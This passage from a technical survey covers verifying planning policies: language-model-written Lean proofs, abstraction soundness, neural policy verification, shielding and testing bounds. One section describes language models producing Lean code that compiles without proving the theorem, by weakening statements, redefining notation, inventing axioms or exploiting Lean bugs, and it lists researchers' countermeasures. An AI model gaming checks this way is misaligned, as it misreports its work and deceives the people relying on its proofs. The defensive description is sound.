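Both procedures write the program first and the proof second. *P³* (2026), a general method for writing verified code, is motivated by the concern that a program written without its proof in mind may lack the invariant or the induction that a clean proof needs. The model therefore makes one plan for both, then writes the program and the proof from it. *P³* was evaluated on benchmarks for verified programming, so it is unclear how much this approach would help with planning problems.

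### Proofs that compile without proving the theorem

Language models sometimes produce Lean code that compiles without establishing the intended result. The model may weaken the theorem, for example by adding an assumption, or by introducing a notation under which the symbol for "and" means "or". It may rely on an axiom that it has made up. Or it may use a feature or a bug of Lean that bypasses the kernel. Stein and colleagues run four checks against this:

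- They reject code that changes how Lean reads later code, such as new notation or macros.
- They check that the final file contains the theorem exactly as they wrote it.
- They check that the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard ones.
- They rebuild the whole file from scratch and run Lean's standalone checker on it.

Pereira and colleagues take similar precautions in their LeanPlan system, which also has a language model write Lean proofs. They ignore the model's report of success, and their controller rejects any file that contains one of Lean's commands for skipping a proof.

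### Twelve of thirteen domains

For each of the thirteen domains, Stein and colleagues obtained a program that passed the tests, on the first attempt in ten domains and on the second in three. They obtained an accepted proof for twelve. The table gives the number of exchanges with the model for the proof, the number of separate Lean declarations (definitions, lemmas and theorems) that the model received and wrote for it, and the total time for program and proof.

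| Domain | Procedure | Exchanges | Declarations received | Declarations written | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | basic | 3 | 92 | 15 | 13 |
| Ferry | basic | 3 | 83 | 7 | 12 |
| Grippers | basic | 3 | 102 | 23 | 13 |
| Heavy | basic | 3 | 76 | 9 | 9 |
| Hiking | basic | 2 | 65 | 16 | 12 |
| Logistics | basic | 3 | 133 | 46 | 20 |
| Satellite | basic | 4 | 116 | 17 | 27 |
| Blocksworld | iterative | 24 | 122 | 42 | 30 |
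| Goldminer | iterative | 36 | 194 | 71 | 47 |
| Miconic | iterative | 11 | 103 | 27 | 25 |
| Rovers | iterative | 45 | 293 | 66 | 54 |
| Spanner | iterative | 36 | 104 | 46 | 49 |
| Transport | iterative | no proof | | | |

Spanner was among the hardest domains, although its proof by hand takes a few lines. The difference presumably comes mostly from details such as the counter, the lists of objects and the shape of the path. But even the slowest domain took less than an hour of computing, which weakens the complaint that proofs need too much expert labour.

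In Transport, the model wrote a program but could not prove it correct. The program may well be correct, since it solved every problem in the easy and medium test sets of the 2023 International Planning Competition's learning track. But that is the same kind of evidence we have for a learned policy that has passed its tests.

The figure of twelve out of thirteen measures how often the model can prove a strategy that is already known to work. Stein and colleagues started with seventeen domains and left out four: Beluga, where language models struggle to find a general plan; two domains whose solvable problems are not straightforward to specify; and Gripper, because it resembles Grippers. For every remaining domain except Rovers, an earlier analysis by hand had found that the strategy's Python version solves every instance.

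All thirteen are also well-known benchmarks, so the model's training data may have included their strategies. Experiments by Pereira and colleagues ease this concern somewhat, because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote search heuristics with accepted proofs for thirteen domains, three of which were new and unpublished at the time.

### An earlier route through abstractions

Before language models could write such proofs, researchers had automated part of the work in a different way. They replaced the whole class of problems with one small *abstract* problem, whose variables are a few features and whose actions raise or lower them. For clearing a block A in Blocksworld, the abstract problem has a number n, for the blocks above A, and a truth value H, for whether the gripper is holding a block. It has two actions:

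- Pick above: if H is false and n is above zero, make H true and lower n by one.
- Put aside: if H is true, make H false.

The goal is n = 0, and alternating the two actions reaches it. Each abstract action has a *refinement*, a short program of real actions. The refinement of "pick above" takes the top block off A's tower. The abstraction is *sound* if its actions match what happens in every concrete problem, so that refining a solution of the abstract problem gives a solution of all of them. (This is a fourth meaning of "sound".)

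Cui, Kuang and Liu (2023), in *Automatic Verification for Soundness of Bounded QNP Abstractions for Generalized Planning*, prove soundness automatically. Their system generates logical formulas for four conditions:

1. Every concrete initial state matches the abstract one.
2. An abstract action is possible exactly when its refinement can run.
3. The refinement changes the features as the abstract action predicts.
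4. Every concrete state that matches the abstract goal is a goal state.

The system passes the formulas to Z3, an automatic theorem prover. If Z3 proves all of them, the system answers "True". Otherwise it answers "Unknown", because an abstraction can be sound without meeting these conditions. The abstract actions must each have a single outcome, and their refinements must contain no loops.

The answer was "True" for all seven examples, and each took between 3.5 and 10.2 seconds. The examples are small problems, such as clearing a block, putting one block on another, carrying balls between two rooms, delivering goods with a single vehicle and walking to the corner of a grid. A person also has to supply the abstraction and the invariants of the domain.

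The balls example shows that errors can still enter through what people supply. As printed, its abstract goal requires only that no balls are left in the first room. The robot achieves this when it picks up the last ball, before delivering it, so the fourth condition fails. The printed formula for the goal check does require the grippers to be free, but it states the implication in the wrong direction, from the concrete goal to the abstract one. These are probably slips in the write-up, because the implication holds in both directions once the abstract goal requires free grippers.

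Two other methods reduce what a person has to supply. Bonet et al. (2019), in *Guarantees for Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning*, derive logical formulas that identify problems on which a given abstraction is guaranteed to be sound. Dong, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *An Automatic Sound and Complete Abstraction Method for Generalized Planning*, generate the abstraction from a single problem. Their program sorts interchangeable objects into bags and gives each bag a counter. For a certain class of domains, they prove that every abstraction built this way is sound. The solution then also works for bags of other sizes.

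Generating the abstractions took seconds, but in six of nine domains, including Logistics and Transport, the solver ran out of time or memory on every problem. In the other three, it solved only simple cases. The method also cannot put objects of a type into bags if some action involves two objects of that type. In Spanner, walking involves two locations, so an abstraction would cover only paths with a fixed set of locations.

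### Why solving every instance implies safety

These theorems are about reaching the goal, but in a deterministic domain they also establish safety, because a plan that reaches the goal cannot have visited a dead end. A program that returns such a plan for every problem in the class is therefore safe for the class.

In Spanner, the theorem rules out leaving too many spanners behind. If the program did so on even one path, however long, the resulting plan would leave at least one nut loose and the theorem would be false. In Blocksworld, the same theorem adds nothing about safety because there are no dead ends.

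The argument also works if the plan passes through the same state twice and leaves it by different actions. A policy that allowed all the plan's transitions could then loop forever, so it would not solve the problem in Bonet and Geffner's sense. But it would visit only states on the plan, all of which are alive.

A program can be safe even if the theorem cannot be proved for it, as when it solves most problems and stops harmlessly on the rest. The lack of a proof for the Transport program is therefore no evidence that it is unsafe.

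One could state a weaker theorem for safety alone. In a deterministic domain, a plan is safe exactly when its last state is alive, so the theorem would require only that some further plan leads from that state to the goal. But proving this for infinitely many problems usually means writing another program to produce the further plans and proving that it works. For example, if the man collects every spanner, walks to the gate and stops, the obvious way to show that he is safe is to add the loop that tightens the nuts, so the weaker theorem saves little work.

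### Proving that a state is hopeless

LeanPlan's proofs concern dead ends more directly. Its heuristics estimate how many steps a state is from the goal, and the proofs show that these estimates are never too high. To establish this, Lean checks that the estimate is zero in every goal state and that no single action lowers it by more than one.

For Spanner, the heuristic adds the number of loose nuts, the number of spanners the man still has to pick up for them, and the distance to the gate. At the start of the small instance this gives 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, which is the length of the shortest plan. If too few usable spanners are left (u < n), the heuristic returns a huge number B, and the search discards the state.

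The condition on single actions then requires that no action lead out of the discarded states, which holds because no action raises the margin u − n.

A set of constraints is sound in Hofmann and Geffner's sense only if it covers every dead end, so proving that discarded states are hopeless is not enough. For example, a heuristic that estimates zero in every state meets both conditions but discards nothing. Showing that the test u < n misses no dead end would require proving that every reachable state with u ≥ n can still be solved. A theorem like that of Stein and colleagues would prove this if it covered the closed class, in which problems may start partway along the path.

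Pereira and colleagues point out that LeanPlan's proofs leave a small gap even for the discarded states. The proofs use B in place of infinity, so they show only that a discarded state has no plan with fewer than B steps, not that the state is a dead end. This matters little in practice, because B is far larger than the length of any plan in their experiments.

### Non-deterministic actions

The PDDL fragment that Stein and colleagues translate has only deterministic actions. In their Lean code, the effect of an action is a function that returns a single state, so the code cannot express that the acrobat may land or may break her leg. A fixed list of actions would not help her either, because her next action should depend on whether she has fallen.

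An extension to FOND problems would need both a program that chooses an action in each state and an effect function that returns all possible outcomes. Safety would probably be easier to prove, since an inductive invariant can prove it without assuming fairness. Proving that the acrobat eventually reaches her goal would also require stating fairness in Lean. A proof that every fair run reaches the goal would again imply safety.

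### A program, not a network

Lean's kernel has checked theorems about programs that a language model wrote. The model is a trained network, but the program runs without it, and the model's mistakes cannot invalidate a theorem that the kernel has accepted. Short learned rules, such as those for Spanner, could also be written as Lean functions and verified in much the same way.

This helps less when the policy is a trained network. A network has no loops that a proof could handle by induction, and no rules that a person could check one by one. The theorem about the program would apply only if the program replaced the network.

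## The case for checking opaque policies one problem at a time

Neural policies scale to very large problems, but nobody can check a network rule by rule. However, someone who wants to use a network on a particular problem may not need to know how it behaves on all the others. A single problem has a fixed set of objects and finitely many states, so a program with enough time and memory can determine whether the policy is safe there.

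### Simulating the run

In a classical problem with a known initial state, this check can take very little compute. If the network always picks one step, the policy has only one trajectory, and a program can simulate it before anyone acts on it. On the small Spanner instance, the simulation takes about eight steps. If the simulated run ends in a goal state, that run is safe. If it fails, no real spanner has been left behind, and the user can try an ordinary planner.

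Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SafeInferCom*, do something similar with language models that plan for robots. Their program pauses the model's reasoning at words such as "wait" or "alternatively" and has the model write out its current plan, which a validator then checks. If the plan is valid, the program stops the reasoning so that the model cannot replace a good plan with a bad one. If the plan breaks a rule, the program can add the validator's diagnosis to the reasoning. This raised the success rate compared with uninterrupted reasoning. Xu and colleagues note that any guarantee is relative to the task description they supply and does not cover omissions in that description or failures of perception.

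A single simulated run is not enough to check a policy when actions have several outcomes or the initial state is only partly known. The policy may then have far too many trajectories to list, even on one problem.

### Grouping states by predicates

*Neural Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) introduced a method for such cases. A state assigns a whole number to each of a fixed list of variables. The network has one input for each variable and one output for each action, and the policy takes the action with the highest output. The user supplies a condition for the possible start states and another for the unsafe states. The method must determine whether the policy can lead from a start state to an unsafe state.

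In the method, *policy predicate abstraction*, a predicate is a condition on the variables, such as x ≤ y, which differs from its meaning in PDDL. States that agree on every predicate form a group. The program draws an arrow from group A to group B if, in at least one state of A, the network picks an action that can lead to a state in B. Every run of the policy follows these arrows, so if no path of arrows leads from a group with a start state to a group with an unsafe state, the policy is safe.

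But a path of arrows need not match any real run, because one arrow may enter a group at one state while the next leaves it from another. A path that matches no real run is called *spurious*.

To decide whether to draw an arrow, the program asks a solver for a state that meets four conditions:

- The state is in A.
- The action is applicable there.
- The action leads to a state in B.
- The network's output for this action is higher than all its other outputs.

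The last condition takes the most computation because it adds a constraint for every neuron. Each neuron is a *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), which outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the solver has two cases to consider for each one. A network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons has up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of cases.

Vinzent and colleagues found that Z3, a general-purpose solver, was far too slow for this. They instead used Marabou, a solver built for neural networks, which treats the variables as real numbers. If Marabou finds no real-number solution, there is no whole-number solution either. If it finds a fractional solution, such as one in which the man holds 1.5 spanners, the program repeats the query twice, once with at most one spanner and once with at least two, and continues splitting until it finds a whole-number solution or rules one out.

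### Refining the groups

In the 2022 version, a person had to choose the predicates. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automated this step by learning from spurious paths:

1. Start without predicates, so that all states form one group.
2. Look for a path of arrows from a start group to an unsafe group. If there is none, report that the policy is safe.
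3. Try to carry out the actions on the path from a real start state, ignoring the network. If this is impossible, add predicates that trace the condition that failed back along the path, and return to step 2.
4. If it is possible, run the network on each state along the way. If it picks every action on the path, report that the policy is unsafe.
5. Otherwise, take the first state where the network picks something else. The arrow exists because of some other state in the same group, called the *witness*. Add predicates that separate the two states, and return to step 2.

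The Spanner instance with one spanner at l1, two at l2 and two loose nuts is small enough to follow by hand. Let d be the number of links to the gate, n the number of loose nuts, m the number of usable spanners the man holds, and g1 and g2 the numbers of spanners on the ground at l1 and l2. He can leave too many spanners behind only when he leaves l2, so every dead end is at the gate, and the unsafety condition is d = 0 and m < n.

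Suppose the network has learned to pick up a spanner if there is one at hand and the man holds fewer than two. Otherwise he walks on, and at the gate he tightens nuts. The verification could go like this:

| Round | Path to an unsafe group | Why the path is spurious | Predicates added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no steps (there is only one group) | the start state is not unsafe | d = 0, m < n |
| 2 | walk | he has only reached l1 | d = 1 |
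| 3 | walk, walk | he has only reached l2 | d = 2 |
| 4 | walk, walk, walk | at l1 the network picks up the spanner | g1 > 0, m = 0 |
| 5 | walk, pick up, walk, walk | at l2 the network picks up a spanner | g2 > 0 |
| 6 | none | | |

In round 4, the domain allows the man to walk straight to the gate, so the path is spurious only because the network does not select that move. In the witness state, he is at l1 and already holds the spanner from there. This state differs from the real one in g1 and m, which gives the two new predicates.

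By round 6, he can reach only one group at l2 with m < n. That group has g2 > 0 and m = 1, and the network picks up a spanner in every state of it. Once m is at least n, it stays that way, because picking up a spanner raises m and tightening a nut lowers both numbers. So no arrow leads to the gate with too few spanners.

Vinzent and colleagues prove that this procedure always ends with the right answer. Each refinement separates at least two states that were in the same group, and there are only finitely many states. The theorem gives no useful limit on the running time, though, since in the worst case every state ends up in its own group.

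*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes a simpler check, *step-wise* verification, which tests whether a policy can pick an unsafe action in a given state or region of states, without considering what happens later. For example, it can check that a robot never moves forward when an obstacle is directly ahead, even if its sensors are slightly off.

For Spanner, one could test whether the network ever walks on from a location that still has a usable spanner. If it never does, the policy is safe on this problem, because it never matches a sound constraint. This check needs no search through groups, but it is stricter than necessary. The example network fails it by leaving the third spanner at l2, although predicate abstraction proves it safe.

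### What the verifier could prove

The 2023 experiments covered 27 policies, each a network with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. The program had 12 hours and 4 GB of memory for each policy. In Blocksworld and in the 8-puzzle, where eight numbered tiles slide on a 3×3 grid, a move may fail, which raises the cost of moving that block or tile. Only some of the networks take these costs into account. The times are for the separating predicates described above, the variant that decided the most cases.

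| Problem | 16 neurons per layer | 32 neurons per layer | 64 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, costs ignored | safe, 9 seconds | safe, 13 seconds | safe, 82 seconds |
| 6 blocks, costs ignored | safe, 4 minutes | safe, 5 minutes | safe, 1.6 hours |
| 8 blocks, costs ignored | safe, 8.1 hours | undecided | undecided |
| 8-puzzle, costs ignored | unsafe, 5 minutes | safe, 11.1 hours | safe, 11.7 hours |
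| 4 blocks, with costs | safe, 6 minutes | safe, 10 minutes | safe, 7 hours |
| 6 blocks, with costs | safe, 40 minutes | safe, 22 minutes | undecided |
| 8 blocks, with costs | unsafe, 3 minutes | undecided | undecided |
| 8-puzzle, with costs | unsafe, 2.2 hours | undecided | undecided |
| Transport | unsafe, 1 second | unsafe, 1 minute | unsafe, 1 second |

The program proved 14 policies safe and 6 unsafe, and left 7 undecided. None of the methods in nuXmv, an established model checker, proved any of the 14 safe. But the table also shows that adding two blocks increased the running time from minutes to hours, and that with eight blocks the program reached an answer only for the smallest networks.

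In these benchmarks, a Blocksworld state is unsafe if too many blocks are on the table, and a Transport state is unsafe if an overloaded truck is on a bridge. These unsafe states are not dead ends. To rule out critical transitions, the user would have to supply a condition that covers the dead ends, as d = 0 and m < n does on the small Spanner instance, because the verifier does not find one itself.

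A policy verified as safe may also fail to reach the goal. In these experiments, the run stops if the network picks an action that is not applicable. A common remedy is to let the policy choose only among the applicable actions. This filter makes the solver's task harder, because the chosen action needs the highest output only among the actions applicable in that state, not among all actions. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024), in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, made verification with this filter several orders of magnitude faster than a baseline version and almost as fast as verification without the filter.

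Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023) extended the method in *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* by looking for predicates that suit the particular policy. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2024) extends it to policies that are ensembles of decision trees instead of neural networks, and replaces Marabou with a solver for such ensembles.

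The most recent extension deals with probabilities. In the 2022 experiments, a car on a racetrack had to have perfect grip, because on a slippery road it can crash under any policy if every action fails. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) instead checks whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state stays below a given bound. Repeating the check with different bounds can narrow down the probability itself. A policy that meets such a bound may still contain critical transitions and so may not be strictly safe, but no strict guarantee is possible on the slippery road.

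### Looking for faults

Finding a mistake is often easier than proving that there is none. *Bounded model checking* looks for an unsafe run of at most a given number of steps. It puts all the steps into one solver query, with a separate copy of the network for each step, so the query grows quickly. In the 2022 experiments, it found short unsafe runs if they existed. But outside the racetrack, it never got beyond seven steps within 12 hours, and for some of the largest networks it did not complete even one. In Spanner, the man needs at least as many steps to reach the gate as there are links, so on a path with 20 links the search would run out of time long before it covered enough steps for him to arrive without enough spanners.

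The six policies that the 2023 program found unsafe all had unsafe runs of four steps or fewer. These experiments therefore give little evidence about how well either method finds mistakes that show up late in a run.

An unsafe run does not show which decision was wrong. If the man is at the gate with one spanner and two loose nuts, his mistake was leaving l2, and nothing he does at the gate can fix it. Geffner and Bonet call that step the "guilty transition", and their learning method needs it as an example of a bad step.

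A program that can tell whether a state is alive can find a critical transition by repeated halving. It checks the state in the middle of the run. If that state is alive, the second half contains a critical transition; if it is a dead end, the first half does. A run of 1,000 steps needs about ten checks. In a classical problem, this finds the only critical transition on the run. In a FOND problem, the run may have entered and left dead ends several times, and halving finds just one of the critical transitions.

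### Guarding the policy while it runs

Verification can find that a policy is unsafe, but that finding alone doesn't help anyone who has to act. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this point and contrasts verification with *shielding*. A shield is a separate component that overrides the policy's unsafe decisions while it runs. The filter that Hofmann and Geffner put around their rules is such a shield, and its constraints are meant for a whole class of problems.

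On a single problem, a program can compute the dead ends instead of learning to describe them. Hofmann and Geffner's labelling procedure finds exactly the dead ends of a FOND problem, and the shield then blocks every action that has a dead end among its outcomes. This shield never blocks more than it has to, and it leaves at least one action in every alive state that is not a goal. However, the program must list every reachable state. In the 2022 experiments, listing just the states that a policy could reach used up all 4 GB of memory on every problem except the racetrack.

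In a classical problem, the shield can avoid this list by using a planner:

1. Before the run, find a plan from the initial state and store it.
2. When the network proposes a step, look for a plan from the state that the step leads to.
3. If the planner finds one, take the step and store the new plan.
4. If it finds none, ignore the network and take the next step of the stored plan.

Every state on such a run is alive, because there is always a plan from it, and the agent never gets stuck. As with WRAPPER, a weak planner only makes the shield stricter than necessary. The network might still keep the agent moving among alive states forever, so the shield should accept only a limited number of its proposals before following the stored plan to the end.

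This shield needs a planner that can solve the problem without the network, and it may call that planner at every step. The network can then at best improve the plan, for example by shortening it. Such a planner may not exist for the large problems that motivate neural policies. FOND problems are even harder, because the shield needs a policy that covers every possible outcome instead of a single plan. Schmalz and Jain's algorithms, which decide whether a given state is safe, are aimed at this kind of question.

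A learned dead-end detector is much faster, but a shield needs one that misses no dead ends. Detectors built for planners, such as those of Ståhlberg, Francès and Seipp, may miss some.

For example, a shield that blocks only states where nuts are loose and no usable spanner is within reach lets the man walk from l2 to the gate with one spanner for two nuts. It blocks him only when he is about to use that spanner on the first nut, and by then he is in a dead end.

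A neural network trained to recognise dead ends can miss some. A shield built on it may reduce failures, but it does not guarantee safety unless someone proves, in a separate verification task, that the network misses no dead end on the problem being checked.

### Why the results stop at one problem

The networks in the verification experiments are not general policies, because they have one input for each state variable. Adding a location to the Spanner path adds a variable for the spanners on the ground there, and the old network has no input for it. One would have to train a new network and verify it from scratch.

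General neural policies usually rely on *graph neural networks*. Such a network gives every object a list of numbers, called its *embedding*. For each atom that is true in the state, each layer combines the embeddings of the atom's objects to compute a message for each of them. The layer then adds up each object's messages and uses the sum to update its embedding. For example, if the man is at l2, their embeddings affect each other. After the last layer, the network combines all the embeddings into one score for the state or for a proposed step. The weights are the same for every object, so the same network works for any number of objects, and thus for a path of any length.

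Policies represented by graph neural networks are still hard to verify. Geffner and Bonet report one set of experiments in which the networks had 30 layers and represented each object with an embedding of 64 numbers. On a problem with 50 objects, such a network computes 50 × 64 × 30 = 96,000 numbers for the embeddings alone, whereas the largest network in the 2023 verification experiments had 128 hidden neurons. In 2023, Vinzent and colleagues described support for graph neural networks as a major step still to come. Even a solver that supported them would need a different query for each number of objects, and in an infinite class there are infinitely many such numbers.

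### What graph neural networks can compute

Researchers can make some general statements about these networks because they know precisely which distinctions the networks can make. They compare the networks with a colouring procedure called the Weisfeiler-Leman algorithm. Every object starts with a colour that depends on its type. In each round, two objects get the same new colour only if they already shared a colour and their neighbours had the same colours in the same numbers. If two objects still share a colour after k rounds, every graph neural network gives them the same embedding after k layers.

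The colours correspond to a logic called C₂, which is first-order logic with only two variables, x and y, plus quantifiers such as "there are at least five y". A formula can reuse a variable once its old value is no longer needed, so C₂ can express that a location is two links away from a spanner. It cannot express a relation that requires tracking three objects at once, such as "x is linked to y through some z". Two graphs get the same colours exactly when no formula of C₂ distinguishes them, so a graph neural network cannot distinguish them either.

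These limits show up in experiments. Geffner and Bonet report that a network of this kind solved 17 of 28 problems in Logistics, a domain about moving packages by truck and plane, and 30 of 41 in Spanner. Logistics needs relations that link two objects through a third. Spanner was hard because information crosses only one atom per layer, and some paths had more steps than the network had layers. Adding the missing relations to the states as extra atoms raised the success rate to 100 percent in both domains. For Spanner, these atoms record which locations can be reached from which others in any number of steps.

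Another remedy is to compute embeddings for pairs of objects, which makes the network more expressive but increases the computation it needs. In a later comparison, this raised the number of Logistics problems solved from 10 of 20 to all 20, but lowered the number of Gripper problems solved from all 18 to 11.

A network with very few layers can express a safe Spanner policy, because the man only has to know what is at his own location to pick up every spanner before walking on. On paths shorter than the number of layers, a network could also count the spanners within reach and the loose nuts and compare the totals, which conditions that only test for zero cannot do. But training may not find weights that give a safe policy.

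Geffner and Bonet also report that networks trained by reinforcement learning solved 18 of 22 Spanner problems with one training method and 15 of 22 with another. If the links in these problems run only one way, every failed run must have ended in a dead end, at the gate with loose nuts and no usable spanner. This is because the policy always takes a step when one is available, and no run in such a problem can go on forever.

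### Provable generalization for networks

Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2025) report the reinforcement learning experiments in *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, first presented in 2023. They conclude that networks can generalize almost as well as policies learned by combinatorial methods, but acknowledge that deep reinforcement learning offers no meaningful formal language for writing down or studying general policies.

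Suppose a network estimates the distance to the goal, and the policy moves to the neighbouring state with the lowest estimate. Ståhlberg and colleagues point out that the policy solves every problem in the class if the estimate falls at every step from a non-goal state in all of those problems. Showing that this condition holds would therefore be a proof for the whole class, with the estimate playing the same role as the tuples in the proofs by hand.

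The inequality is difficult to establish for infinitely many states. The training procedure that Geffner and Bonet describe penalises the network whenever the estimate fails to fall by at least one. If the penalty reaches exactly zero, the policy solves the training problems. For all other problems, we can only expect the pattern to continue. Whether tests can provide stronger assurance is a separate question.

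### When one problem is enough

The usual reply is that people use a policy on particular problems, never on a whole class. A mechanic has one path, one set of spanners and one set of nuts. If the policy is safe on that problem, he isn't affected if it fails on a path with 500 locations. A proof for the whole class can also fail because of a problem that will never come up.

This reply is strong in classical planning. When the model and the initial state are known, simulating the policy on a problem gives the same guarantee for that problem as a theorem about the class, and simulation works for a network of any size. The theorem's advantage is that it gives the guarantee before the problem is known. A user who relies on simulation learns whether the policy works only after the problem is known, and needs a fallback if it doesn't. This matters most when there is no time to run a planner instead,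 or when a system's builder has to make guarantees before knowing the customers' problems.

The reply is currently weaker when outcomes are uncertain. Simulation doesn't settle the question in that case, and the published run times for predicate abstraction are for small networks that each fit a single problem size. For a general neural policy in such a domain, a shield is a better choice if the problem is small enough to list its states or if someone has proved a set of constraints sound.

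## Whether finitely many problems can settle the matter

Checking finitely many problems would be enough if there were a size limit such that any policy safe on all problems up to the limit is also safe on all larger ones. A person can work out such a limit for some classes, but no general method can do so for every class, because a policy's first critical transition may come at the end of an arbitrarily long computation.

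### A policy that runs a Turing machine

A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of instructions. Given the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, the table determines what to write, which way to move, and which state comes next. The machine halts if it enters a special halting state. No algorithm can decide, for every machine, whether it halts when started on a blank tape.

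One can turn any such machine into a planning domain. The objects are tape cells and clock ticks. Each line of the machine's table becomes an action that carries out that step and uses up one tick. Another action, "stop", achieves the goal and is applicable until the machine halts. After that, no action is applicable.

Instance n has a blank tape of 2n + 1 cells with the head in the middle, and a clock with n ticks. The head moves at most one cell per step, so it cannot leave the tape before the clock runs out. Every instance is solvable, since the agent can stop immediately.

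Let d be the number of ticks left, and let g be true once the agent has stopped. The policy has two rules:

- {¬g, d > 0} ↦ {d↓}
- {¬g, d = 0} ↦ {g}

The agent runs the machine until the clock runs out and then stops. Until the machine halts, every state is alive, because the agent could still stop. Once the machine halts, the agent is in a dead end. The only critical transition is the step in which the machine halts, so the policy is unsafe on instance n exactly when the machine halts within n steps. It is safe on all instances exactly when the machine never halts. An algorithm that decided safety for every domain and policy could also decide whether any given Turing machine halts, so no such algorithm exists.

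The policy is very simple, and it always stops because each step uses up a tick or reaches the goal. Its safety can still be impossible to decide. *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* (Apt and Kozen, 1986) is the standard source on such limits for systems that can have any size.

Testing can fail even when the policy runs a small machine. One Turing machine with five working states and two symbols halts after exactly 47,176,870 steps. The policy that runs it is safe on the first 47,176,869 instances and unsafe on all the rest.

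### Searching for a failure and searching for a proof

A program that goes through the instances in order of size and checks every state the policy may reach will eventually find a violation if the policy is unsafe. If the policy is safe, the search never ends, and the instances checked so far never establish that the rest are safe.

A second program could meanwhile look for a proof of safety by checking all Lean proofs in order of length. If every safe policy had such a proof, one of the two programs would always finish, and together they would decide safety. Since that is impossible, some safe policies have no proof of safety in Lean, assuming Lean proves only true statements. The same holds for any other reliable proof system.

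Proofs can be hard to find even where this limit does not matter. *Hierarchical Decomposition and Analysis for Generalized Planning* (2022) states that people can prove termination for only a small subset of the general plans that terminate.

None of this rules out a proof for a particular domain, such as the one for Spanner.

### What tests do show

Hofmann and Geffner's program accepted a policy on a problem after ten successful random runs. If a policy fails on a fraction p of its runs, it passes this check with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. The last column gives the number of runs needed to observe at least one failure with at least 95 percent probability.

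| Share of runs that fail | Chance of passing ten runs | Runs needed to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 26% | 5% | 10 |

Ten successful runs on one problem are compatible with a failure rate of about a quarter. Repeating the ten runs on many problems helps if the policy has the same weakness on all of them. A policy that failed 5 percent of its runs on each of 100 problems would have almost no chance of passing every check. If it had this weakness on only one of the 100, it would pass them all about 60 percent of the time.

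A similar calculation applies to problems instead of runs. Suppose someone draws 980 problems independently at random from some distribution and the policy fails on none of them. If it failed on a fraction q of the problems in that distribution, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)⁹⁸⁰, which drops to 5 percent when q is about 0.3 percent. We can say with 95 percent confidence that the policy fails on at most about 0.3 percent of such problems.

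This assumes that the test on each problem is reliable. If the policy fails in 5 percent of its runs on each bad problem, ten runs detect a bad problem only 40 percent of the time, and the bound rises to about 0.8 percent.

The number 980 is the size of the Tireworld test suite. Using transition constraints, Hofmann and Geffner's program solved every problem in the suite, but their experiment does not quite fit the calculation. Four of the problems were training problems, and the program did not retest earlier problems after learning a new policy, so a policy it later discarded may have solved some of the smallest ones. These details matter little for the larger problems, which all tested the final policy.

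A more serious limitation is that the bound applies only to problems drawn from the same distribution as the test problems. The Tireworld problems had at most 100 objects, so the calculation gives no bound for problems with 200. Problems can also differ in ways other than size. WRAPPER's second attempt at a Spanner policy let the man leave spanners behind whenever there were more at the next location. If no location in the test problems has more than one spanner, this never happens, and the policy passes any number of tests.

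A safe policy must have no failures, but even within the distribution, the bound on the failure rate never reaches zero. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million problems without a failure.

### Classes that grow in one direction

In some classes, a finite check establishes that a policy works on every problem. According to *Hierarchical Decomposition and Analysis for Generalized Planning*, Levesque studied classes in which problems vary in a single number, and proposed checking plans with loops for values of that number up to some bound. In *A Correctness Result for Reasoning about One-Dimensional Planning Problems*, Hu and Levesque (2010) then proved that finite means suffice to verify a plan for a class they call one-dimensional. They also built a verification algorithm on this result, and a planner that uses it to generate provably correct plans.

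A restricted version of Spanner shows how a finite check can cover paths of any length. This version has one nut, at least one spanner, and at most one spanner at each location between the shed and the gate. Suppose the man's choice depends only on whether there is a spanner where he stands, whether he is holding one, and whether he is at the gate.

If the man makes a critical transition, he walks away from the last available spanner empty-handed. We can remove the rest of the path so that this step takes him straight to the gate. Each time he leaves a location, he either is or isn't holding a spanner, and he either has or hasn't left one behind, which gives four combinations. If the path has more than four locations, he must leave two of them with the same combination. We can then remove the locations after the first of these two, up to and including the second. On the shorter path he makes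 the same choices as before and again arrives at the gate without the spanner he needed.

We can repeat this until at most four locations remain. A policy of this kind that is safe on every path with up to four locations is therefore safe on all paths. (A closer look shows that one location is enough, because he has empty hands throughout a failed run.)

The full Spanner class does not meet the one-number condition, because the path length, the number of spanners and the number of nuts can all grow independently. The argument with four combinations also fails, because the man may leave any number of spanners behind and the number matters.

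### Three problems that are enough for Spanner

A finite check is still possible for the full class if we restrict the policies instead. Consider any policy whose rules use only the features c, d and n, the numbers of usable spanners at the man's location, links to the gate and loose nuts. Assume that there are no spanners in the shed or at the gate. Such a policy is safe on the whole class if it is safe on these three problems:

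| Locations between shed and gate | Spanners | Nuts | Possible critical step from l1 | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 1 at l1 | 1 | walk to the gate | falls from 1 to 0 |
| l1, l2 | 1 at l1, 1 at l2 | 2 | walk to l2 | stays at 1 |
| l1, l2 | 1 at l1, 2 at l2 | 3 | walk to l2 | rises from 1 to 2 |

To see why, suppose the policy makes a critical transition on some problem in the class. In that transition the man walks away from a location with spanners, so c, d and n are all above zero before the step. During the step, d falls, n stays the same, and c may fall, stay the same or rise. Since rules test only for zero and for the direction of each change, the policy must also allow the step in the table with the same change in c.

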